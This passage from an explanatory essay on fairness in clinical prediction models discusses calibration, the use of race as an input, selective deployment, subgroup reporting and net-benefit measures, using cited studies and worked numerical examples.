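separately in each group, where s is the score and p is the actual risk. The *intercept*, a, should be 0 and the *slope*, b, should be 1. (Researchers often estimate the intercept with the slope fixed at 1.) If the slope is 1 but the intercept is −0.7, the actual odds of disease are about half what the model predicts, and a score of 20% means a risk of about 11%. If the intercept is 0 but the slope is 0.5, the scores are too extreme, so that 10% means 25% and 90% means 75%. The latter often happens when a model has learned quirks of its training data. The curve is still worth plotting, because it can bend away from the diagonal even when both numbers look right.

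Small groups are again a problem. If 100 patients in a group each have a 10% risk, the number who turn out to be ill can easily range from 4 to 16, so a developer should show the uncertainty around the calibration curve.

Widely used scores fail this check. *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* (Chakradeo, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Framingham Offspring Risk Score, which predicts type 2 diabetes, overestimated the risk for non-Hispanic white Americans and underestimated it for non-Hispanic Black Americans. The paper also discusses SCORE2, a European score for cardiovascular disease. Its developers calibrated it to the average risk in each of four regions of Europe, but studies in the Netherlands found that it performed worse for people of low socioeconomic status and people of non-Dutch origin.

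Calibration can also worsen over time. Coots and colleagues report that an older American equation for cardiovascular risk came to overestimate risk in every racial and ethnic group. Researchers attribute this to changes in risk factors such as smoking and to better prevention and care.

If a group's scores are consistently too high or too low, a developer can often correct them by applying that group's fitted equation. If the equation's slope is positive, the correction doesn't change the order of patients within the group, so it makes the scores more accurate as probabilities but no better at separating ill people from healthy ones.

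### Calibrated but useless

A model can be perfectly calibrated within each group and still fail to separate high-risk patients from low-risk ones. Suppose it gives everyone the average risk in their group, 17.5% in group A and 10% in group B. These scores are calibrated, but the AUC is 0.5 in each group. If doctors test everyone whose score is above 10%, they will test all of group A, including 500 people whose risk is only 5%, and nobody in group B, where 200 people have a risk of 30%.

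Comparing error rates would expose this failure, since the true positive rate is 100% in group A and 0% in group B. But if the threshold were 9%, doctors would test everyone in both groups, and the same useless model would satisfy equalized odds. A low AUC would reveal the problem at either threshold.

In a milder and more plausible version of this fault, a developer might use a valuable blood test to predict risk in group A but leave it out for group B. The scores could be calibrated in both groups, but group B's would be less informative, with more people close to the average. Calibration therefore shows that scores match the actual frequency of disease, but not that the developer has made an equal effort for each group. Checking for equal effort also requires measuring how well the scores discriminate between people with and without the disease in each group, and asking whether available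 information would improve this.

### Skin cancer models with similar AUCs

Dominique, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Calibration in Algorithmic Fairness Benchmarking*, show how an audit can miss miscalibration. They tested the top three models from a 2020 melanoma-detection contest with 3,308 teams. On 10,982 of the contest's images, 261 of them showing melanomas, the winning model had an AUC of 0.949. Among people under 50, its AUC was 0.955 for women and 0.931 for men. Among older people, it was 0.942 for women and 0.955 for men. Neither difference was statistically significant, so an auditor who compared only AUCs would have found no evidence of unequal performance.

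They then checked the winner's calibration with a method that does not need a list of groups in advance. Auxiliary models learn to predict where the actual rate of melanoma differs from the score, using variables such as age, sex, body site and hospital. If they can predict these errors in patients they have not seen, the original model must be miscalibrated for at least some people. The auditor then shuffles one variable at a time to find which ones the result depends on.

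The method showed that the winner overestimated risk for some patients and underestimated it for others. Dominique and colleagues conclude that overestimation was the larger problem on the contest images. Age was the patient characteristic most closely linked to both errors.

They regard the winner's 3,157 false alarms, against 2,469 and 2,294 for the runners-up, as further evidence of overestimation. This is a mistake, because they set each model's threshold to catch 95% of melanomas. Halving every score would also halve the threshold, so the number of false alarms and the AUC would stay the same. The contest ranked teams by AUC, so the teams had little incentive to produce accurate probabilities.

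Dominique and colleagues set the calibration test's tolerance to zero, so any systematic departure from perfect calibration counted as a failure. The result does not show how many percentage points the scores were off by, or whether the errors would change anyone's treatment.

On another 603 images, from a cancer centre in New York, the winner's AUC fell to 0.850 and its scores were again too high for some patients and too low for others. These images came with each patient's skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from I (lightest) to VI (darkest). Only 22 were from people with type IV skin, including three melanomas, and none were from people with types V or VI, which is too little data to assess fairness for these groups by any measure.

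The study also weakly supports using group information. Dominique and colleagues examined two of the many networks in the winning model, only one of which received patients' age and sex. On the contest images, age was strongly linked to overestimation in the network without this information, but not in the network with it. But when they tested the network with this information on the New York images, age was still linked to both kinds of error.

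### Race as an input

Many people object when a model uses race to predict disease, though few object when it uses age. *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening* (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2023) measured what race adds to a model that predicts diabetes from age and body mass index. It used the same national health survey as the diabetes models described earlier.

Without race as an input, the model was badly calibrated. About 2% of Asian patients with a score of 1% had diabetes, while just under 1.5% of white patients with a score of 2% had it. Adding ten other variables, including waist size, family history, income and health insurance, did not solve the problem, but adding race and ethnicity largely did. If developers should use any information that improves accuracy in each group, this looks like a clear case for including race.

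However, the extra accuracy changed few decisions. Guidelines recommend a blood test for people whose risk of diabetes is above about 1.5%, and most people were on the same side of that threshold with either model:

| Group | Same recommendation with or without race | Average gain per person, as a share of the cost of one screening |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 84% | 7.7% |
| White | 93% | 1.6% |
| Hispanic | 96% | 0.05% |
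| Black | 97% | 0.04% |

In their later review, Coots and colleagues found that 94% of people overall would get the same recommendation whether or not the model included race. Including race increased the total benefit of screening by only 0.2%.

The gain is small because the people whose recommendations change are close to the threshold. Coots and colleagues assume that detecting a case of diabetes is worth 70 times the cost of a screening. In units of that cost, screening a person with risk p is therefore worth

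70 × p − 1

which is zero at a risk of about 1.4%. Someone with a 2% risk who misses a screening loses 0.4 units, and someone with a 1% risk who has an unnecessary one loses 0.3. Missing a person with a 10% risk would cost 6 units, but leaving race out of the model rarely causes a mistake that large.

In *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*, Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025) obtained similar results for three other diseases. Whether or not the model included race, 98% of people would get the same decision about treatment to prevent cardiovascular disease, 97% about drugs to prevent breast cancer and 95% about lung cancer screening. Including race increased the total benefit by about 0.5%, 4.5% and 1.1%, respectively. These results depend on the assumptions that the models with race were accurate and that detecting disease is equally valuable in every group.

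Race matters more when patients compete for care, because the risk threshold for treatment is then much higher than the point at which care becomes worthwhile. In a hypothetical example where only the quarter of adults at highest cardiovascular risk can have statins, including race increases the benefit to Black patients by about 15%.

Averages also may not show which patients benefit. The diabetes model changes the recommendation for about one in six Asian adults, and that might reasonably matter more to a doctor with many Asian patients than the overall figure of 0.2%.

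The harms of using race are harder to measure. It may stigmatize patients, encourage the belief that races are biologically distinct, or reduce trust in doctors. One controversial example is a calculator that estimates a woman's chance of a successful vaginal birth after a caesarean. It gave Black and Hispanic women a lower chance than otherwise similar white women, and critics feared that doctors were therefore steering them towards another caesarean. Chakradeo and colleagues state that doctors did this, while Coots and colleagues describe it only as a hypothesis.

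The calculator's developers have since removed race and report similar overall accuracy, but they did not report accuracy by racial group, so it is unclear whether the change made predictions worse for anyone. A newer set of cardiovascular equations is a better precedent. It replaces race with a measure of neighbourhood deprivation, and its developers report that it is suitably calibrated for Black adults.

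The advice to use all available information is therefore too simple. Before adding race to a model, a developer can look for a more direct measure of whatever race stands in for, then check how many decisions race would still change and how much those changes would matter to patients. For diabetes screening, the benefit may be too small to justify including race, at least outside the Asian population.

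### When one group is still badly served

If a model remains much less accurate for one group, the developer can collect more data from that group or look for a better test. Either may take years, and meanwhile a hospital has to decide who should have access to the model.

Vandersluis and Savulescu (2024), in *The selective deployment of AI in healthcare*, compare three options. The hospital can wait until the model works well for everyone, use it for everyone now, or use it only for the groups in which it works well. They defend the last option, *selective deployment*, in some circumstances.

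Vandersluis and Savulescu's simplest case is breast cancer. Researchers at the University of Cambridge used data from almost a million women to build a model that predicts how patients will fare under different treatments. They left out men, who have about one case for every hundred in women and whose disease differs biologically. Vandersluis and Savulescu think this was right, because withholding the model from women would have denied many of them a benefit without helping any men, and using it for men could have led to the wrong treatment.

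Melanoma is a harder case because dark-skinned patients have suffered historic injustice, which may partly explain the lack of data about them. In the United States, about 30 light-skinned people get melanoma for every dark-skinned person who does. In 2020, Google scientists published a model that identified 26 skin conditions and later became the basis of an app called DermAssist. Only 46 of the 16,530 samples used to train the model, and one of the 4,146 used to check it, came from people with the darkest skin type.

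How well the app works for dark-skinned patients is not publicly known. Vandersluis and Savulescu argue that if it raises more false alarms among these patients but still helps them overall, they should have access to it, along with accurate figures for its sensitivity and specificity in people like them. If it does them more harm than good, there is a strong case for offering it only to light-skinned people while researchers urgently collect more data.

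This reasoning compares the care each group gets with the model to the care it would get without it. The size of the gap between groups does not alone determine whether the model should be used. A model with a true positive rate of 90% in one group and 75% in another should be available to both if doctors would otherwise find only 60% of cases in each, provided it doesn't raise too many false alarms. If doctors already find 85% of cases in the second group, using the model there could make care worse.

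Vandersluis and Savulescu attach conditions to excluding a group. Developers should explain openly why they have excluded it and when they expect to include it. Health services should make it easier for excluded patients to see a doctor, and train doctors to recognize disease in them. The case for exclusion is weaker if developers could obtain the missing data fairly soon. A company as rich as Google may have no good excuse, and the argument does not readily extend to a common disease such as diabetes, for which there are plenty of dark-skinned patients to study.

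One objection is that people who are already worse off should not have to wait longest for better care. Vandersluis and Savulescu accept that this group deserves priority, but not absolute priority. They follow Derek Parfit's view that benefits to worse-off people count for more, but that a large enough benefit to others can outweigh them. A more practical objection is that companies may never serve the excluded group once they have a product that sells to the majority. Vandersluis and Savulescu therefore want regulators to demand a scientific reason for any exclusion and a timely plan to end it.

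Selective deployment also requires a reliable way to identify whom to exclude. That is easy when the model works badly for men, but much harder when it works badly for people with a combination of characteristics that nobody has identified. Software that detects unfamiliar patients might help, though Vandersluis and Savulescu note that it may be unreliable. If exclusion isn't workable, they would rather delay the model for everyone than knowingly harm the group it serves badly.

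### What developers should report

None of these decisions is possible unless developers publish results for each group. The TRIPOD+AI checklist from Collins and colleagues has 27 main items, several of which concern differences between groups. Researchers should report:

- known health inequalities between groups
- whether they assessed the outcome in the same way in every group, which may help readers spot label bias
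- the model's performance in important subgroups, with confidence intervals
- any recalibration for particular groups
- any methods they used to make the model fairer, and why they chose them.

The checklist defines fairness in general terms, as not discriminating against people because of attributes such as age or sex. It gives no formula and does not require equal error rates. Collins and colleagues also say that it covers how to report a study and does not prescribe how to develop or evaluate a model.

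American regulators take a broadly similar approach. In January 2025 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance recommending that companies test medical devices containing AI in relevant subgroups before selling them, because good results in some groups can hide poor results in others. FDA Law Blog's *AI May Make Your Device More Efficient* (2025) explains that companies should plan these analyses in advance and that the subgroups should generally include sex, age, race, ethnicity, features of the disease, and the site where the data were collected.

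The FDA's draft guidance focuses on whether a device is safe and effective in each group, rather than whether its error rates match. A device that performs badly in a subgroup may be unsafe for those patients, and the company may have to market it to a narrower population, which is in effect a form of selective deployment. The separate 2024 federal rule against discrimination through clinical algorithms doesn't require equal accuracy either.

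The guidance was still a draft in May 2026, according to Chen's *FDA AI-Enabled Device Software Guidance* (2026). In August, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI. In October, Taylor reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026) that AI guidance was among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

The usefulness of reporting by subgroup depends on the measures a developer chooses. Collins and colleagues ask researchers to name and justify their measures, and give discrimination and calibration as examples, but a study could follow the checklist and still report only the AUC for each group. The melanoma models show why the AUC alone is not enough. A doctor deciding whether to order a biopsy also needs each group's calibration curve and the number of patients with the disease who were included in it.

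## Comparing the clinical benefit each group receives

A second alternative to equalized odds is to add up the benefits and harms to each group from the decisions doctors make using a model's scores. Calibration and AUC describe the scores themselves, not how those decisions affect patients.

### Net benefit

The usual measure is *net benefit*. If doctors flag everyone whose risk is above a threshold t in a group of n people, and this produces TP true positives and FP false positives, then

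net benefit = TP / n − FP / n × t / (1 − t)

The fraction t / (1 − t) converts false alarms into the same unit as detected cases. At a threshold of 10%, a false alarm counts as one-ninth of a detected case. *Determining the Target Population That Would Most Benefit from Screening*, a study of liver disease, gives the example of a doctor who would accept ten liver biopsies to find one case of cirrhosis. This doctor has a threshold of 10%, because they would accept nine needless biopsies for one diagnosis.

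Missed cases do not appear in the formula, but they still count, because every ill person the model misses is one true positive fewer.

Everyone in groups A and B has a risk of either 5% or 30%. Per 1,000 people, a 10% threshold leads to 150 detected cases and 350 false alarms in group A, and 60 detected cases and 140 false alarms in group B. The net benefit is (150 − 350/9) / 1,000 = 0.111 in group A and (60 − 140/9) / 1,000 = 0.044 in group B. This means the model does as much good as finding 111 cases per 1,000 people in group A, or 44 in group B, without any false alarms.

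Some of that good might have been possible without a model. The hospital could simply flag everybody in a group, or nobody. Flagging nobody always has a net benefit of zero. Flagging everybody has a net benefit of 0.083 in group A, but in group B the 900 false alarms exactly cancel the 100 detected cases:

| Net benefit | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy without a model | 0.083 | 0 |
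| Model with one threshold | 0.111 | 0.044 |
| Gain over the best policy without a model | 0.028 | 0.044 |
| Model adjusted to satisfy equalized odds | 0.089 | 0.035 |
| Gain over the best policy without a model | 0.006 | 0.035 |

Group B gains more from the model than group A does, although its true positive rate is only 60%, against 85.7% in group A. Comparing only these rates would suggest the opposite. Group A gains less because so many of its members are at high risk that testing everyone was already a reasonable policy.

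Both groups lose net benefit when the hospital adjusts its decisions to satisfy equalized odds. In group A, it stops flagging 99 people at 30% risk, each of whom would have added 0.3 − 0.7/9, or 0.22 of a detected case, on average. In group B, it starts flagging 175 people at 5% risk, each of whom subtracts 0.06 on average. Equal opportunity would leave group A's net benefit at 0.111 but cut group B's to 0.016.

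The choice of threshold affects some of these results. If t were 20%, a false alarm would offset a quarter of the benefit of a detected case. The best policy without a model would be to flag nobody in either group, and group A would gain more from the model (0.063) than group B (0.025). But the changes that equalize the error rates would still harm both groups at any threshold between 5% and 30%.

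Net benefit also shows that a model that gives everyone their group's average risk is useless, even though it is calibrated. Its net benefit is 0.083 in group A and zero in group B, no better than having no model.

### Groups with different amounts of disease

*Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues, 2024) explains that net benefit doesn't account for how much disease a group had to begin with. This matters when comparing groups, though not when comparing two models in the same group. For example, a policy of treating nobody has a net benefit of zero in every group, yet it leaves 175 ill people untreated in group A and 100 in group B. Scores of 0.111 for group A and 0.044 for group B therefore don't show that the model leaves group A better off.

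They therefore propose the *subgroup net benefit*:

subgroup net benefit = 1 − p + λ × net benefit

Here p is the disease's prevalence in the group and λ is the share of the disease's harm that treatment removes. The formula averages these values over everyone in the group: 1 for an untreated healthy person, slightly less than 1 for a treated healthy person, λ for a treated ill person and 0 for an untreated ill person. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues suggest setting λ to the relative risk reduction found in trials of the treatment.

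If treatment removes 90% of the harm, groups A and B have these scores per 1,000 people:

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 825 | 900 | 75 |
| Treat everyone in group A and nobody in group B | 900 | 900 | 0 |
| Model with one threshold | 925 | 940 | 15 |
| Model adjusted to satisfy equalized odds | 905 | 931 | 26 |

Group A gets a higher net benefit from the model than group B but is still worse off because it has more disease. Equalizing the error rates widens the health gap between the groups from 15 to 26, because group A loses more from the adjustment than group B does. The same would be true for any treatment that does some good.

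Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues advise developers to compare each group's score before and after a model comes into use, and to look for ways to raise the lowest one. They tried this on 477,558 people in UK Biobank, a large British research database. Their model predicted who would develop type 2 diabetes within five years, and they assumed that doctors would refer people with a risk above 15% to a lifestyle programme that prevents 58% of cases:

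| Score per 10,000 people | Asian | Black | Other | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody joins the programme | 9,380 | 9,572 | 9,679 | 9,801 |
| Doctors use a model that includes ethnicity | 9,435 | 9,597 | 9,690 | 9,808 |
| Gain | 55 | 25 | 11 | 7 |

The group that started with the lowest score had the largest gain. A model without ethnicity underestimated the risk for Asian people, and their gain was 32 points smaller. The estimates are less certain for Asian and Black people, who made up only 2.1% and 1.6% of the participants.

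They also tested a policy of sending a random 5% of people to the programme. This policy satisfies equalized odds perfectly, because in every ethnic group it selects 5% of the people who will develop diabetes and 5% of those who won't. It reduced the gap between white and Asian people by 25 points, but only by making both groups worse off.

### Statins and the risk of heart disease

Some researchers who once used equalized odds for clinical models later preferred net benefit. In *Creating Fair Models of Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease*, Pfohl, Coulet and colleagues (2019) called equalized odds "more appropriate in a clinical setting" than demographic parity, because it allows a model to use a real relationship between group and disease. They trained a model to predict heart attacks and strokes from the records of 250,509 Stanford patients. They also trained a second network to predict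 each patient's race, sex or age group from the risk score and the true outcome, and trained the first model to make that prediction harder.

The AUC fell from 0.773 to 0.742 when the characteristic was race, 0.743 when it was sex and 0.694 when it was age. At 7.5%, the guideline threshold for prescribing statins, the racial groups' false negative rates became much more similar, but their false positive rates became less similar. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledged that such trade-offs needed to be judged in their medical and social context.

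That paper weighed equalized odds against demographic parity, which is a weak competitor in medicine. Stephen Pfohl and Nigam Shah, who had worked on it, then took part in a study that judged equalized odds by its effect on patients. Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*, used American insurance records to predict ten-year cardiovascular risk in people aged 40 to 75 who had no history of cardiovascular disease and had not taken statins. They assumed that statins reduce everyone's risk by 27.5% and do the same small amount of harm to everyone who takes them. For a person with risk s, the benefit of a statin after subtracting the harm is then

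0.275 × (s − t)

With a threshold of 7.5%, a person at 20% risk gains the equivalent of a 3.4-point reduction in risk, while a person at 5% risk loses 0.7 points. As in diabetes screening, a mistake near the threshold does little harm, but an error rate counts all mistakes equally.

Pfohl and colleagues compared an ordinary model, trained on everyone together, with separate models for each group, models penalized for unequal performance across groups, and models trained to improve results for the worst-served group. No alternative consistently had a higher net benefit than the ordinary model in every group. A few did slightly better in some groups, but only because their scores happened to be better calibrated near the threshold. After the researchers adjusted each model's thresholds to correct for miscalibration, no alternative beat the ordinary model in any group.

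In the ordinary model, Black patients had the highest true positive and false positive rates and Asian patients had the lowest, matching the order of the groups' disease rates. Strong penalties for violating equalized odds almost eliminated these differences, but substantially reduced net benefit in every racial and ethnic group. The penalties pulled everyone's score towards the average, so the model underestimated risk for high-risk patients and overestimated it for low-risk patients. Resetting the thresholds recovered most of the lost benefit, but made the error rates at least about as unequal as in the ordinary model.

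A weak penalty did little harm and improved calibration, because the ordinary model had slightly overestimated risk. This improvement is weak evidence for equalized odds, since a developer could have recalibrated the scores directly.

The study concludes that unequal error rates are likely to mislead when a disease is more common in some groups than in others. It recommends developing a model that fits each group well, checking its calibration and choosing a threshold that reflects the benefits and harms of treatment. This advice assumes that the recorded outcomes are equally accurate in every group, that people with the same risk benefit equally from treatment, and that everyone above the threshold can be treated.

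A developer could also train a model to maximize net benefit. This is difficult because net benefit changes abruptly when a patient's score crosses the threshold, and standard training methods need a measure that changes gradually. *Optimizing for the decision not the prediction* (Gorgels, Barreñada and colleagues, 2026) introduces a smooth approximation of net benefit for use in training.

### Choosing between outcomes

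A hospital that knows how much each group would benefit under each policy still needs a rule for choosing a policy. The simplest rule is to choose the one with the greatest total benefit. Another rule, *maximin*, is the counterpart of minimax fairness and chooses the policy under which the worst-off group does best. *MEDFAIR* (2022), a comparison of fairness methods for medical images, treats equality between groups as important when care is rationed, but suggests that maximin may suit diagnosis better because it fits a doctor's duties to do good and avoid harm.

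A *no-harm* rule forbids any change that makes a group worse off. Tan, Wang and colleagues, in *Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts*, require that no group's prediction error be larger than under an ordinary model trained on everyone. Their method trains a specialized model for each group, then uses it only if it does better than the ordinary model on that group's validation data. Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2019), in *Fairness With Minimal Harm*, defend a weaker rule that lets a developer reduce performance for one group to narrow a gap, but not unnecessarily. They argue that even someone willing to sacrifice some performance for equality should start from a model that does no unnecessary harm.

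Belhadj, Park and colleagues (2024) argue in *Positive-Sum Fairness* that a wider gap between groups is acceptable if overall performance rises and no group's performance falls, as when one group improves more than another. They compared four chest X-ray models that used patients' race in different ways. Removing demographic information from the images narrowed the gaps between groups. Giving the model race as an input widened the gaps but improved overall performance. Under their rule, the model given race is acceptable if no group did worse than before.

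Suppose the hospital has been treating everyone in group A and nobody in group B, so that both groups have a subgroup net benefit of 900. The model with one threshold raises group A to 925 and group B to 940. It has the greatest total, is best for the worse-off group, and harms neither group. The positive-sum rule also permits it. Only someone who wants equality for its own sake would have a reason to keep the old policy.

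Whether a model passes the no-harm rule depends on what it is compared with. The equalized version of the model, under which the groups score 905 and 931, harms neither group compared with the old policy but harms both compared with the same model using one threshold. A developer who reports that a fairness method does no harm should say what the alternative was. The best available alternative is usually the more informative comparison.

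*Demographic-Agnostic Fairness Without Harm* describes *preference-based fairness* as requiring that each group prefer its own outcomes to those it could have had under another group's arrangements. The equalized model fails this test for both groups. Group A's net benefit is 0.089, but it would be 0.105 if the hospital treated its members by group B's rule. Group B's is 0.035, and would be 0.036 under group A's rule. With a single threshold, the same rule applies to both groups, so neither would benefit from switching.

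Total benefit, maximin and no-harm favor the same policy here because treating a person in one group does not reduce the care available to the other. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues make the general point that if care is plentiful, choosing the best policy for each group also produces the greatest total, because the population's score is the average of the groups' scores, weighted by size.

The rules can conflict when care is scarce. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues built a second model, for lung cancer screening, and compared five groups ranked by neighbourhood deprivation. At a threshold of 1.5%, the model selected just under 5% of people for a scan. The most deprived fifth gained the most, and its gap with the least deprived fifth fell from 42 to 38 points per 10,000 people. They then supposed that the health service could scan only 3% of people, so it had to raise the threshold for some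 people.

Choosing thresholds to help the most deprived fifth, instead of to maximize the total, improved that group's score by up to 4.2 points and reduced the overall score by at most 0.8. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues call the overall difference very small. But if the five groups are the same size, the other four must lose about two points each on average. Total benefit and maximin favour opposite ends of the range of possible thresholds. The no-harm rule does not decide between them, because either policy can be better for everyone than no screening. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues suggest giving decision makers the whole range of options, and note that more scanners would ease the trade-off.

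Developers can sometimes avoid the conflict by improving the model. Yao, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing the fairness of AI prediction models by Quasi-Pareto improvement*, studied 360,455 ultrasound images of thyroid nodules from ten Chinese hospitals. Adding more images of the most common cancer at first improved a model's recognition of two rarer types but eventually worsened it. A new training method reduced the gaps in AUC by 0.21 and 0.11 for the rarer cancers while maintaining performance for the common one. It also narrowed the gap between specialist and community hospitals by 0.17. Patients do not know which type of cancer they have until after the diagnosis, so developers could not have offered them separate thresholds or models by type and could help them only through better training.

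### When a doctor makes the decision

Most diagnostic models advise a doctor, who then makes the decision. In *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, Grote and Keeling (2022) argue that patients can complain of unfairness only about the doctor's decision, so equal error rates in the algorithm are neither necessary nor sufficient for fair care.

Their main example is an algorithm that Pierson and colleagues developed to assess knee pain from X-rays. Doctors usually grade arthritis of the knee on a scale that researchers developed in the 1960s by studying white British people. That scale explains little of the extra pain that Black patients report. Pierson and colleagues trained their algorithm on a diverse group of patients, using the patients' own reports of pain, and it explained much more of this extra pain.

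Grote and Keeling imagine a doctor who is right about 90% of white patients and 70% of Black patients, and an algorithm that is right about 70% of white patients and 90% of Black patients. If the doctor relies on the algorithm whenever it is more likely to be right, decisions could be about 90% accurate for both groups. If a developer equalized the algorithm's performance by reducing its accuracy for Black patients to 70%, the algorithm would look fair, but neither it nor the doctor would be right about more than 70% of Black patients.

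The example is optimistic because it requires the doctor and the algorithm to know when they are likely to be wrong. Grote and Keeling reject the cruder solution of having the algorithm assess Black patients and the doctor assess white ones, which would be degrading and leave the doctor's biases unchanged. They also cite evidence that doctors, especially inexperienced ones, rely too heavily on algorithms.

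The opposite problem can also occur. In an experiment on criminal justice by Green and Chen, people who saw an algorithm's risk assessments tended to adjust them upwards for Black defendants and downwards for white ones. Grote and Keeling know of no similar study in medicine but think the same could happen there. If it did, equal error rates in the algorithm would offer patients little protection. A hospital that wants to know whether a model is fair in practice should therefore count true and false positives among doctors' final decisions and use those counts to calculate each group's net benefit.

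### Disputed values and unequal access

To calculate net benefit, someone has to decide how many false alarms a detected case is worth. But according to *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*, a study of breast radiotherapy, nobody can measure this value in most applications. Doctors also disagree about it. According to *RETFound-enhanced community-based fundus disease screening*, some might act on a 10% risk of a blinding eye disease, while others would wait until the risk was 20%.

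The usual response is to plot net benefit across a range of plausible thresholds, which is called a *decision curve*. If one model is better in every group throughout the range, disagreement about the threshold doesn't matter. If the better model changes within the range, doctors and patients know they have to discuss which threshold to use. The range should reflect the value of treatment. *Accelerometry and dual-scale neighborhood indicators for screening of MoCA-defined cognitive impairment* instead centres its range on the prevalence of the condition, which does not directly affect how much good a diagnosis does. The same study compares models by net benefit but checks subgroups by equalized odds, so it does not show how much each group would benefit.

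Comparing groups without net benefit still requires a value judgement, which net benefit would at least make visible. *Beyond Demographic Balance* (2026), a study of models that predict death in hospital, found that accuracy, sensitivity and false positive rates can support different conclusions about the same fairness method. It concludes that choosing a method for a hospital requires either a clinically meaningful threshold or explicit weights for each kind of mistake. In groups A and B, equalized odds implied a value for each detected case that was about eight times as high in one group as in the other.

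Because treatment may help or harm some groups more than others, Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues allow each group its own threshold and its own λ. But this flexibility can be dangerous when the difference comes from poor access to care. Suppose a detected case is worth nine false alarms if the patient gets treatment, but only half of the detected patients in group B can get it. On average, a detected case in group B is then worth only 4.5 false alarms, so the best threshold for that group rises from 10% to 1 / (1 + 4.5), or 18%. Doctors would flag a person at 15% risk in group A but not in group B, and group B's unjust lack of access to treatment would be used to justify detecting less of its disease.

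A hospital can guard against this by calculating the benefit twice, once for the care patients now receive and once for the care they should receive. If only half of the 60 people whose disease is detected in group B get treatment, the group's net benefit falls from 0.044 to 0.014. The difference of 0.030 is the benefit the group would gain from better access. Equalized odds would not reveal this loss, because the model's error rates stay the same. *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* likewise warns that using a fair model does not guarantee equitable outcomes.

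Treatment can also fail to help because it addresses the wrong cause. Grote and Keeling point out that if Black patients' extra knee pain came from stress or physically demanding work rather than the knee itself, more surgery would do harm, even if the algorithm predicted pain accurately.

Another objection is that a policy can have a high total benefit and still be unjust. It might greatly help one group while slightly harming another that is already worse off. This is a good reason to report the benefit to each group separately, as Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues recommend, and to give extra weight to the group with the lowest score. Neither step explains why that score is low. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that their approach, like other statistical tests of fairness, does not account for how racism and economic inequality produce differences in health.

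Even a group's own score can hide harm to some of its members. If the hospital used to flag everyone in group A, it found all 175 cases. With the model it finds 150, so 25 people whose disease would have been detected now go untreated. The group still gains overall because 475 healthy people no longer receive a false alarm. The 25 can fairly say that the model made them worse off. The best reply is that nobody could have told them apart from the 475 in advance. Each of the 500 had a 5% risk, and at that risk the test could be expected to do them more harm than good.
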